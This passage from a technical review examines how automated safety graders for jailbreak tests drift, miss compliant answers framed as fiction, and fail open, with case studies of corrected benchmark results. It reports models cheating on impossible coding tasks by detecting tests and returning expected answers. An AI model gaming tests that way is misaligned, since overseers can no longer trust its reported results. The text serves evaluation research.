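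Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would become stricter or more lenient without changing how well they agreed with human graders, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A team that tracks agreement would therefore have some warning, though correlation alone can miss a change in strictness. Correlation measures whether two graders rank essays similarly, and it stays the same if one of them marks every essay 100 points lower. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores were up to 219 points apart.

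The difference matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Calibrating it with 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but the calibrated grader also passed 16% of the essays when it should have failed them. Having both versions grade the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect a new version. This caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays.

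### How to tell a changed system from a changed grader

When a live product's scores fall, the operator has new answers and perhaps a new grader as well. Li separates the two explanations with anchors, the fixed set of human-labelled answers mentioned earlier, whose scores should shift only if the grader does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, have the grader score all the anchors, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. Li's main setup uses 200 anchors.
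2. As the product produces new answers, run a monitor that raises an alarm if their quality scores fall.
3. After every fifth new answer, pick an anchor at random and have the current grader score it again. A second monitor raises an alarm if the gap from the human scores moves away from its starting value.
4. If the first monitor raises an alarm, wait for a set number of further answers. If the anchor monitor has raised an alarm by the end of that period, blame the grader. Otherwise, blame the system.

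The anchor monitor works like a series of small bets that the grader has changed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap on each anchor is

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where g₀ is the average gap at the start and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. The stake grows if the grader has become harsher, and a second stake with the sign reversed grows if it has become more lenient. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Li's first dataset has five grading criteria, so there are ten stakes. Setting the alarm at 100 for each keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 10%.

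Suppose g₀ is 0.5, λ is fixed at 0.8, and the grader starts marking every anchor 0.2 lower. Each gap falls to 0.4, so each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.08. The stake passes 100 after 60 anchors, or 300 new answers.

The false-alarm limit holds no matter how often someone checks the monitor, unlike the limit for an ordinary significance test. When Li ran an ordinary test at the 5% level after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

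Li tested the method on simulated streams built from real answers and real grader scores, one stream of general assistant answers and one of summaries. These are the results with 200 anchors:

| What changed | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Grader only: a newer, more lenient version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Grader given stricter instructions, with or without a worse system | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
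| System only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

In half of the runs in the middle row, the product had also got worse. Li counts "grader" as the correct verdict there because a changed grader can't be trusted to judge the product. That is reasonable, but a "grader" verdict doesn't rule out a problem with the product, so the operator still has to check the product with a working grader.

The result in the first row is also limited, because Li's main monitor looks only for falling scores. A more lenient grader could therefore never have caused a false alarm about the system. In safety testing, leniency is the more dangerous change because it can hide unsafe answers. The anchors detected the more lenient grader, but only after a median of 498 further assistant answers. A release test with a few hundred answers could end before then, so it would make more sense to regrade all the anchors before the test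 begins.

Too few anchors make the method unreliable. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 answers, it detected the lenient version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In another test of this setup, with an artificial shift towards harsher grades, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers.

The method also assumes that the human labels remain a valid standard and that a change in the grader will affect its average gap on the anchors. A change confined to one topic may shift that average too little to notice. A change like Gemma's, stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones, may largely cancel out in the average. For a safety grader, an operator could reduce this risk by tracking known unsafe answers separately from known safe ones.

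### From essay scores to safety verdicts

The four 2026 experiments used research proposals, essays, summaries and general answers. None used two successive versions of a safety grader to grade the same stored answers to attack prompts. It is therefore unknown how much an upgrade typically changes an attack success rate, or in which direction. Pozzobon and colleagues come closest, but their work concerns toxic language, and a model can help with a harmful request in polite language.

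The same mechanism should apply to any safety grader that compares a score with a threshold. If a new version of the grader scores answers slightly lower, some of those just above the threshold will fall below it. The effect may be smaller than in essay grading, since many answers in a safety test are plain refusals that score far from the threshold. It could still be large for attacks that produce half-compliant answers.

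A collapse like Mistral-Small 3.2's would be harder to notice in a safety test. Someone ranking proposals would soon see that nearly all of them had the same score, but a safety grader that labels every answer "safe" produces a run with no failures. Zhang and Yang's warning sign, more than half of the items with one score, doesn't work here because a good safety grader also labels most answers safe. To detect the collapse, the operator needs stored answers that people have judged unsafe. If a new version misses one unsafe answer in ten, the chance that it still catches all 20 in a stored set is 0.9^20, or 12%. With 50 stored answers, the chance is about 0.5%.

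The grading method can greatly change the result of a safety test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 96.0% for attacks in less widely spoken languages when graded by keyword, and 2.7% when graded by a Qwen3 model. Keyword graders typically count an attack as successful if the answer lacks a standard refusal phrase, so a refusal in another language or a meaningless reply can count as harmful. Few operators would make such a drastic change by accident, but a report that omits the grading method leaves out something that could account for almost all of the attack success rate it gives.

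A grader's verdicts depend on both its instructions and its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six jailbreak graders on the same answers. Five of them used the same underlying model with different instructions and scoring steps, and their error rates still differed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety graders and found that they mostly applied their own standard of what was unsafe, even when the written policy set a different one. Replacing the model could therefore change the grading standard even if the policy stays the same.

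Safety graders can also refuse to grade an answer. Mu chose a model with its safeguards removed because ordinary models sometimes decline to process harmful text. If an update made a grader more cautious, the grader might return no verdict on some of the worst answers. A script that ignores errors, like Promptfoo's sample gate, would then calculate the pass rate from the remaining answers.

### Why a pinned grader can lose accuracy

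Pinning the grader prevents all of these version changes, but its accuracy also depends on the answers it receives. Suppose a safety grader catches 90% of unsafe answers that give openly harmful instructions and 40% of those that present the same content as fiction. If 80% of a product's unsafe answers are of the open kind, the grader catches

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

If a new version of the product gives mostly fictional ones, with the proportions reversed, the grader catches

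0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

In this invented example, 6% of all answers in each version are unsafe, and the grader raises no false alarms. The measured attack success rate falls from 4.8% to 3.0%, even though the product is no safer and neither the grader nor its instructions have changed.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, observed a similar loss of accuracy with customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. Two language models tried to predict the average rating, using prompts that the researchers periodically improved. After conversation 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings in the stream. They made no updates between conversations 163 and 265, so the same grader was used on both sides of the change.

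In one type of stream, the typical error rose for 10 of the 12 setups. One went from 0.38 to 0.67 points and another from 0.34 to 1.04. The other two setups improved slightly or moderately. The setup that began at 0.38 was 54% more accurate than its original prompt before the change and 8% less accurate just after it. Tuning on the earlier conversations may have made it too specialised, though Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. They ran each setup only three times per type of stream, so the individual figures are rough.

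New models can cause the same problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders to pick the correct answer to a question from two options. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. All the graders were less accurate on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Retraining the graders on newer answers improved their accuracy, so outdated training was at least part of the cause, though newer models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

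Safety testing shows signs of this too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the accuracy of unchanged safety graders varied with the attack and the model that answered. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) left one category of attack out of its results after finding a limitation in its grader.

Li's anchors wouldn't reveal this kind of failure. A pinned grader keeps giving the old anchors the same scores, so the anchor monitor raises no alert while the measured attack success rate falls. To detect the problem, someone has to hand-label a sample of the product's current answers, including many that the grader called safe, because the unsafe answers it missed are among them.

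## Checks of automated grades against human labels

Labelling answers by hand also shows whether a grader was accurate in the first place. Several researchers checked safety graders this way in 2026. Some graders agreed closely with people, and others did little better than chance.

An automated grader can label an unsafe response safe or a safe one unsafe. Even if every label is right, the summary grade for a run can mislead, because readers may take "passed" to cover more than the run tested.

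### Four graders and 596 answers

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four graders on the same 596 model answers, which HarmBench's developers had collected to check their own classifier. The graders were that classifier and three small general-purpose models that were given a short instruction to decide whether the answer complied with the harmful request. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct.

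Gao compared them on two measures:

precision = unsafe answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged

recall = unsafe answers flagged ÷ all unsafe answers

Recall is another name for sensitivity. The counts and rates in the last three columns follow from Gao's figures:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Unsafe answers caught, of 270 | Safe answers wrongly flagged, of 326 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
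| Human majority | | | 270 | 0 | 45.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 263 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 175 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 47 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 16 | 2 | 3.0% |

A confusion table sets a grader's verdicts against the human labels. This is the one for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
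| **Grader: unsafe** | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| **Grader: safe** | 223 | 323 | 546 |
| **Total** | 270 | 326 | 596 |

The grader's labels give an attack success rate of 8.4% (50 of 596), well under the 15% limit in Promptfoo's sample gate. The human labels give 45.3%, so the grader's low recall turns a clear failure into a pass. Someone who reviewed only the 50 flagged answers would find the grader right on 94% of them and would not see the 223 successful attacks it missed.

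Low precision does the reverse. Suppose a much safer model gives 20 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the HarmBench classifier makes errors at the same rates as in Gao's test. It catches 97.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 52 in every 326 safe ones, or 16%:

| | Actually unsafe | Actually safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: unsafe** | 19 | 156 | 175 |
| **Grader: safe** | 1 | 824 | 825 |
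| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The gate stops this model because its measured unsafe rate is 17.5%, although its true rate is 2%. The classifier hasn't changed, but its precision has fallen from 83.5% to 11% because there are now far more safe answers that it can wrongly flag. Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the grader's precision, but using the published precision of 83.5% would give 14.6% here. The correction described earlier, which uses sensitivity and specificity, doesn't depend on how common unsafe answers are. In practice a safe model's answers would include many plain refusals, so the false-alarm rate would probably be below 16%.

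The comparison favours the classifier, since its makers built the dataset to validate it. The three general-purpose models are all small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so their recall doesn't indicate how well a large current model would do. Gao also found that adding harmless-looking framing around an unchanged harmful answer can change a grader's verdict.

### Compliant answers labelled "evasive"

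*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows one way that small graders miss unsafe answers. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine published jailbreak styles and collected 900 answers each from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Eight graders with the same instructions then sorted the answers into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish.

| Grader | Compliant, Qwen's answers | Compliant, Gemma's answers | Not refused, Qwen's answers |
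|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% |

The graders gave Qwen similar refusal rates, but their compliance rates for it differed by a factor of almost 25. The reference grader labelled 152 of Qwen's answers compliant. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 8 of those answers compliant, 118 evasive and 26 refusals.

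The grading instructions described an evasive answer as one that turns to fiction, role-play or an educational overview without giving usable detail. Several of the jailbreaks ask for the harmful content in those forms. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B detected none of the 26 compliant answers written as fiction, while gpt-oss-20b detected all of them. Bin Safi infers that the small graders respond to the form of an answer, but didn't test this by changing the instructions. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss model.

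A grader can have high overall agreement with the reference labels even if it never uses one of them. When Llama-3.1-8B graded Gemma's answers, it never used the "compliant" label, but its grades still matched the reference on 78.0% of the answers. Because 71.6% of the reference labels were refusals, a grader that called every answer a refusal would have scored almost as well.

The reference grader probably misses unsafe answers too. Bin Safi had people label a sample from each set and weighted the results to represent all 900 answers. By the human labels, 27.1% of Qwen's answers were compliant, compared with 16.5% by the reference grader's labels on the same sample. For Gemma, the figures were 28.2% and 14.9%, but that sample was small, and the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 18.8% to 40.8%.

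Labeling decisions also affected the results. Some answers explained how to prevent the requested harm, such as how to protect card data when the prompt asked how to steal it. Counting these answers as evasive rather than as refusals raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Together with two other decisions, this raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate changed by only 0.2 points. Non-refusal rates also differed by the source of the prompts. According to the reference grader, Qwen failed to refuse 58.1% of prompts built on the public benchmark MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% of those built on AdvBench. Adjusting for topic reduced the gap to 11.4 points, which could be due to chance.

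Bin Safi proposes a check that needs no human labels. Several graders label the same answers, and the tester counts how often each grader uses each label. A grader fails if its count for a label is no more than a third of the second-highest count for that label. The comparison leaves out any grader that agrees with the reference no more often than it would by always giving the reference's most common label. For Qwen's answers, the second-highest count of compliant answers was 204, so the cut-off was 68. Llama-3.1-8B (9), Gemma 2 9B (15) and Qwen3-8B (64) failed, and Llama-3.3-70B (110) did not.

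The check applies only if some grader uses the label for at least 10% of answers. This limits its value for a release gate, because a model close to passing will often fall below that threshold. On answers from a third model, Phi-4-mini, no grader labelled more than 8.6% compliant. The check therefore raised no warning, even though the grader Llama-3.1-8B identified only 2 of the 41 answers labelled compliant in the reference.

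Bin Safi also asks anyone who publishes a jailbreak rate to report eight things:

- the grader's exact name and size, the number of calls per answer and how the tester combined them
- how often the grader used each label
- the full grading instructions, and the effect of any revision
- the rule for answers that neither refuse nor deliver anything harmful
- the temperature settings, and how often the grader disagrees with itself
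- the source of the harmful requests and any filtering
- details of any human labelling, or a statement that nobody did any
- both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate

### Six ways of reaching a verdict

Mu measured the six jailbreak graders mentioned earlier against two sets of human labels. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers with the refusals removed, and people judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

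| Grader | How it reaches a verdict | F1, JailbreakQR | F1, JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| StrongReject | Checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| HarmBench | Applies a classifier trained for the task | 88.5% | Third |
| JailbreakRadar | Requires the answer to meet three criteria | Below the top three | Below the top three |
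| JailMeter | Extracts the relevant parts of the answer and judges those | Below the top three | Below the top three |
| JailbreakBench | Asks a model for one overall verdict | 81.2%, the lowest | 69.6% |

JailbreakBench's accuracy on JailMeter-Eva was 85.5%, but labelling all 330 answers safe would score 77.9%. Its precision was 64.7%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. JADES wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attacks in the same set.

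The graders that break the decision into parts did best, and Mu suggests this structure helps. But the JADES team also created JailbreakQR and may have built the same idea of a successful jailbreak into both. JADES's lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence because the team behind a rival grader created that dataset.

### Which answers people check

The HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test and 88% of the time on JailbreakQR, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* it was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests. Much of this difference probably comes from how the answers were chosen. In that study, people labelled only answers that a version of StrongReject had already flagged, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The researchers also balanced the harmful and harmless answers before measuring accuracy.

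People judged only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful. One of the attacks can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, and each try is another chance for the grader to flag a harmless answer by mistake. These errors make a model look less safe than it is, whereas those in Bin Safi's study make it look safer. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongReject had passed, so the study doesn't measure how many unsafe answers the grader missed.

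Using several graders together didn't solve the problem. For some harmful requests, the four graders in the study were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

Sampling also affects how serious a grader's errors appear. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* checked 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. People disagreed with one verdict in the unsafe group and 13 in the safe group. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore describes its harm rates as mild underestimates. But suppose the same error shares held in a run where the grader flagged 5% of answers:

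0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 13% = 17.3%

The true rate would be more than three times the reported one. The share of missed answers may well be lower in such a run, because more of the unflagged answers would be plain refusals, but an operator would have to label some of them to find out. Other graders err in the opposite direction. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people relabelled 11.33% of the grader's "unsafe" answers as safe and fewer than 2% of its "safe" answers as unsafe.

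### How garak measures its own graders

An operator can look up accuracy figures for some of garak's graders, or detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines a "hit" as a response that shows the fault the detector looks for, and a "pass" as one that doesn't. Each detector gives a response a score, and garak's *Scan evaluation* explains that 0.5 or more counts as a hit by default. The developers compare these verdicts with labelled responses, calculate precision and recall for hits, and rank the detectors by F1:

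| Tier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Above 0.8 |
| Good | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| Moderate | Above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| Poor | Above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| Critical | 0.2 or below |

On this scale, the HarmBench classifier in Gao's results would rate as "Excellent" (0.90), Phi-3.5-mini as "Good" (0.72), Qwen2.5-7B as "Poor" (0.29) and Qwen2.5-3B as "Critical" (0.11). F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't always suit a safety gate. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.45 has an F1 of 0.62, so it would rate as "Good" while missing more than half of the unsafe answers. Recall is more useful than F1 to an operator worried about false passes.

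The developers haven't measured the sensitivity and specificity of every detector. When there are at least 30 results, garak prints a confidence interval beside the attack success rate. According to its reporting documentation, garak adjusts this interval for the detector's errors if it has those two figures, and otherwise calculates the interval as if the detector were perfect. For the earlier run with 30 flags in 1,000 responses, an interval based on a perfect grader runs from about 2% to 4%. Allowing for a grader that misses half of the unsafe answers raised the upper end to 8%. A result can therefore look more precise when the detector hasn't been measured.

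F1 is harder to interpret for detectors that match strings, because they apply fixed rules that may not cover a new kind of answer. One of them, like the keyword graders described earlier, counts a hit if an answer contains no standard refusal phrase. According to garak's documentation, the phrases come from ChatGPT's messages in a dataset used to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot. If a model apologises in one of these phrases and then gives the harmful instructions, the detector counts the answer as a refusal. The detector for a jailbreak called DAN looks for a marker that the jailbreak tells the model to include, so it misses answers that comply but omit the marker. The tool now offers a trained refusal classifier as well as the phrase list.

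These rules can greatly affect a scan's results. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scanners Lie* that 82% of the detectors built into garak 0.13.2 used rules such as string matches. They regraded the answers from 25 attack categories with a language model, and its grades differed from the detectors' on more than 5% of answers in 22 of them. The grades differed on more than half the answers in six categories, and on 97% in one. Two graders guessing at random with even odds would differ only half the time, so 97% suggests that the model and the detector were using nearly opposite definitions of success.

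Erez and colleagues estimate that replacing the detectors raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. But their reference labels came from another language model, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

### When people disagree

Human labels are a reliable standard for some answers. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people independently rated whether answers were unsafe and agreed on 182 of 183, after the researchers excluded two ratings marked uncertain.

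Two people who labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 responses harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both people marked 93 of the 171 responses that at least one of them marked. The two sets of labels give attack success rates of 15.3% and 9.8%, so a test with a 15% limit would pass or fail depending on who did the labelling. The automated grader marked 163 responses harmful and agreed with the first person more often than the two people agreed with each other.

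When one person supplies all the labels, a grader's low recall may partly reflect that person's judgment. A majority vote among three people gives a steadier standard, though the annotators may still differ slightly. The three annotators in *Reading Scene States* (2026) put the attack success rate on the same 50 answers between 76% and 82%. The rate was 80% by their majority label and 72% by the automated grader.

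Disagreement is greater on borderline items. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,275 prompts that were hard for classifiers to place. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.55, compared with 0.963 in the study where people agreed on 182 of 183 answers. The new labels matched those in the source dataset, WildGuardMix, for only 72% of the prompts, though these labels were for prompts, not responses.

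Some disagreements between graders and people come from different definitions of harm. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. StrongReject gives a low score to an answer that is vague or unconvincing. Both definitions are reasonable, and a grader built for one will look inaccurate when measured against the other. People can also make the same mistakes as graders. When Gao had two people check 80 answers with harmless-looking framing, the framing misled one of them in two cases.

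Many reference labels come partly from models. garak's developers combine human labels with labels from language models, and Bin Safi's reference grader is a language model. This makes large datasets affordable, but a grader that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model will appear more accurate than it is. Labels also depend on which model produces them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples they labelled from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

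### What one grade covers

Even when every automated grade is correct, the grades support only a narrow conclusion. In an example from garak's *reading the results*, a report on GPT-2, an early language model, marks 20 outputs "PASS" because none contained a word from a list of insults that refer to animals. The same 20 outputs fail another check because three contained insults about mental disability. Even for the animal insults, finding none in 20 outputs can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that they appear in up to 13.9% of the model's outputs.

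Toolmakers say much the same in their documentation. garak's developers answer "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity, and warn that scores from different probes aren't comparable. Giskard, which makes another scanner, tells users that a scan without findings means only that "these generated scenarios did not break it". Such warnings are easy to lose once a pipeline reduces the report to one word. garak's summary score is meant to be simple enough for users to compare systems at a glance, so people are more likely to read it without the warnings.

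A summary also depends on what the tester counts as success. On 100 of Bin Safi's prompts, which hid the request in a code or cipher, the reference grader classified one of Qwen's answers as a refusal and none as compliance. Most were evasive, and a few were gibberish. The attack success rate is 99% if success means that the model didn't refuse and 0% if it means that the model gave harmful content. Comparing rates based on different definitions would violate Chouldechova and colleagues' condition of conceptual coherence. The leaderboard average that mixed refusal tests with tests for harmful language had a similar fault.

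The number of attempts per prompt also affects the score, as in the earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods. garak now reports "hit@5", the share of prompts that draw at least one unsafe answer in five tries. If a model gives one unsafe answer in five tries at each prompt, its ordinary attack success rate is 20% but its hit@5 is 100%.

A run may include answers that the grader couldn't score. garak leaves these out of the totals and counts them separately. If the grader couldn't score any answer in a category, the category shows 0 passes out of 0 and no failures.

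## Cases in which a fault in the test suite changed a result

If a tool counts the answers its grader can't score, users can see the problem. Some faults are harder to see because part of the test stops working while the software still reports an ordinary score. One of the most detailed recent accounts of this kind of fault comes from outside AI safety.

RCAEval is a public benchmark for methods that diagnose software failures. Large web applications consist of many small services, and when one breaks, a diagnostic method reads measurements from all of them and ranks the likely causes. A method's accuracy is the share of failures for which it ranks the faulty service first. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) reran the released code for *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* and found two faults that changed results without any error message.

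### A broken method with a plausible score

One of the methods, CausalRCA, appeared to run normally even when it had failed. It uses a function from the Python library scikit-network that the maintainers removed in version 0.32. RCAEval's requirements set a minimum version of the library but no maximum, so a fresh installation could fetch a version without the function. The code then caught the resulting error and returned the measurements in the order of the input file's columns as its diagnosis.

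Hu and colleagues found this by checking whether a method's ranking matched the column order. It matched in all 30 cases they tested with version 0.33.0 of the library and in none with version 0.31.0. Any score for CausalRCA under the newer version would therefore depend on the order of the columns in the file.

The other fault, which the same check exposed, was in the data. On an application called Online Boutique, CausalRCA seemed to beat a rival method, CIRCA, by 18.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 29.1. But 50 of the 125 input tables had a duplicate column heading, and on 49 of them CIRCA failed and returned the column order. After Hu and colleagues removed the duplicate column, CIRCA's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 67.2%, and CausalRCA trailed it by 5.6 points. The new interval runs from a deficit of 14.4 points to a lead of 3.5, so the repair removes the evidence that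 CIRCA was worse but doesn't establish that it is better.

CIRCA scored 22% on the 50 faulty tables before the repair and 82% after it. Nearly all of the 22% was luck, because the right service happened to come first in the file. Someone would probably have looked for a bug much sooner if the score had been zero.

RCAEval's maintainers have since fixed both faults. Hu and colleagues also found that the benchmark came with two versions of the input tables for its other two applications, and that the program read the version that didn't match the documentation. Their own first runs used that version too, and they noticed only because a method called BARO scored far below its authors' published figures. On one application, CIRCA led a method called RCD by 31.5 points with the tables that matched the documentation and trailed it by 9.6 points with the others, and neither interval included zero.

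RCAEval is not a safety benchmark, and its results don't measure how often safety tests break. The same fault can occur in safety tests because it requires only a dependency that can change and code that replaces an error with a default answer. Both are common in safety tools, where the default answer is often "no attack succeeded".

### Failing open

A safety test fails open when a probe that doesn't load, times out or can't be scored drops out of the results or counts as safe. *Position* (2026) describes an extreme case in software for testing AI agents on research tasks. Two parts of the software interpreted the same message differently, so it recorded every script failure as a success. The paper reports that the software's own tests missed the bug and that the developers found it only by going through the database.

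Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, list twelve defects in their own test of how models respond to disguised requests. Six made the models look safer than they were. For example, their grader counted an answer as a refusal if it only repeated the disguised text, and a check that they had tested and documented never ran in the program that produced the results. They argue that the testing process itself favors such errors, because nobody has a reason to look for a bug when a run shows no successful attacks. One defect made the models look less safe, because a jailbreak grader flagged 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless requests. This is one team's review of one test, so it shows what kinds of fault can occur but not how common they are.

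The same study shows how a faulty probe can produce a pass even though the model receives it and replies. A version of Mistral 7B refused all 100 harmful requests written in a mathematical bold alphabet. It also refused all 100 harmless requests in that alphabet, because it couldn't read either set. Without the harmless requests, the test would have counted its refusals of the harmful ones as resistance to the attack.

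Missing answers affect a result differently depending on how the script counts them. In this invented example, a pack has 200 probes, of which 50 time out. The grader labels 9 of the other 150 answers unsafe, and the gate allows an attack success rate of up to 5%:

| Treatment of the 50 missing answers | Calculation | Attack success rate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 9 ÷ 200 | 4.5% | Passes |
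| Dropped | 9 ÷ 150 | 6.0% | Stops |
| Counted as unsafe | 59 ÷ 200 | 29.5% | Stops |

Dropping the missing answers amounts to assuming that they would have resembled the rest. That may be wrong, since a long set of harmful instructions takes more time to write than a short refusal and is more likely to hit a time limit. If u answers are unsafe and m are missing out of n probes, the share of unsafe answers in a complete run would lie between

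u ÷ n and (u + m) ÷ n

In the example, that is anywhere from 4.5% to 29.5%, which is too wide a range to show whether the product meets the limit.

Hu and colleagues found a case in which dropped answers raised a published score. The method TraceRCA crashed on 17 of 90 failure cases in one application. RCAEval's published accuracy for it, 66%, can be reproduced only by leaving out those 17. Over all 90 cases, the accuracy is 53.3%. Dropping the crashes changed which method scored higher in only 1 of 71 comparisons in that release, but a gate depends on the score rather than the ranking.

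They keep every case in the denominator and score invalid outputs as zero. This is strict when the score measures accuracy, but lenient when it measures attack success rate, because every missing answer then counts as a failed attack. To be equally strict, a safety team has to count missing answers as unsafe, or at least report the upper limit that doing so would give.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biological tasks, obtained a scored verdict in 4,627 of 5,136 runs, leaving 9.9% without one. A missing answer isn't always a fault, because a provider's safety filter can block a request before the model answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals.

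Garak keeps a separate count of unscoreable outputs, called "nones" in its reporting documentation. The invented run would appear as 141 passed, 150 evaluated and 50 nones. The report file also records whether each prompt was never sent, answered but not graded, or graded. An operator can use these entries to find probes that never ran. But if every output in a run were unscoreable, a script that looks only for unsafe verdicts would let the product through, so a gate should also require a minimum number of graded answers.

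### Safety results that developers corrected

HealthCraft tests whether AI agents act safely in a simulated emergency department. It has 195 tasks, and an agent that breaks a safety-critical rule gets zero for that task. In early results that the developer had already circulated, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.730 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.264. The *HealthCraft* paper (Dent, 2026) then reported six bugs in the software around the agents. One made the evaluator ignore qualifying details when it checked an agent's actions. Another, similar to the fault in CausalRCA, made the program silently use five built-in medical conditions if the full library of 370 wasn't available.

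Dent regraded the stored runs with the repaired evaluator. This changed 611 verdicts, 602 of them from "satisfied" to "unsatisfied", so the old evaluator had mostly been too lenient. In new runs with all six bugs fixed, Claude's score fell to 0.634 and GPT-5.4's rose to 0.546. Claude's lead shrank from 0.466 to 0.088, which Dent calls a re-ordering of the models even though Claude led both times. GPT-5.4 had probably suffered more from the tool bugs because it followed the tools' instructions literally, while Claude adapted to the error messages. Dent didn't test the six fixes separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

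Anthropic corrected a safety figure for two of its models in 2025. Its original report on the Claude 4 models, published in May, included a test of how often a model cheats on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The report gave cheating rates of 5% for Claude Opus 4 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the models were instructed not to cheat. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with a later model, corrects these rates to 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4, which reverses the order of the two models.

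Anthropic added the correction to the original report in September. The correction doesn't explain what the error was or how it was found, so the fault could have been in the grader, the calculation or the copying of a number. The corrected report still shows that the instruction cut Opus 4's cheating from 51% to 19%. The instruction made no clear difference to an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated 78% of the time without it and 80% with it.

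*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how the software framework around a model affects its measured safety. On one multiple-choice test, two frameworks scored 48 points apart. The paper traces much of the gap to scoring code that could mistake a stray letter in a response for the chosen option. The researchers found the bug by reading the raw outputs side by side, and fixing it cut the gap to 15 points. Their main pipeline already checked that each letter was a valid option, so its results weren't affected.

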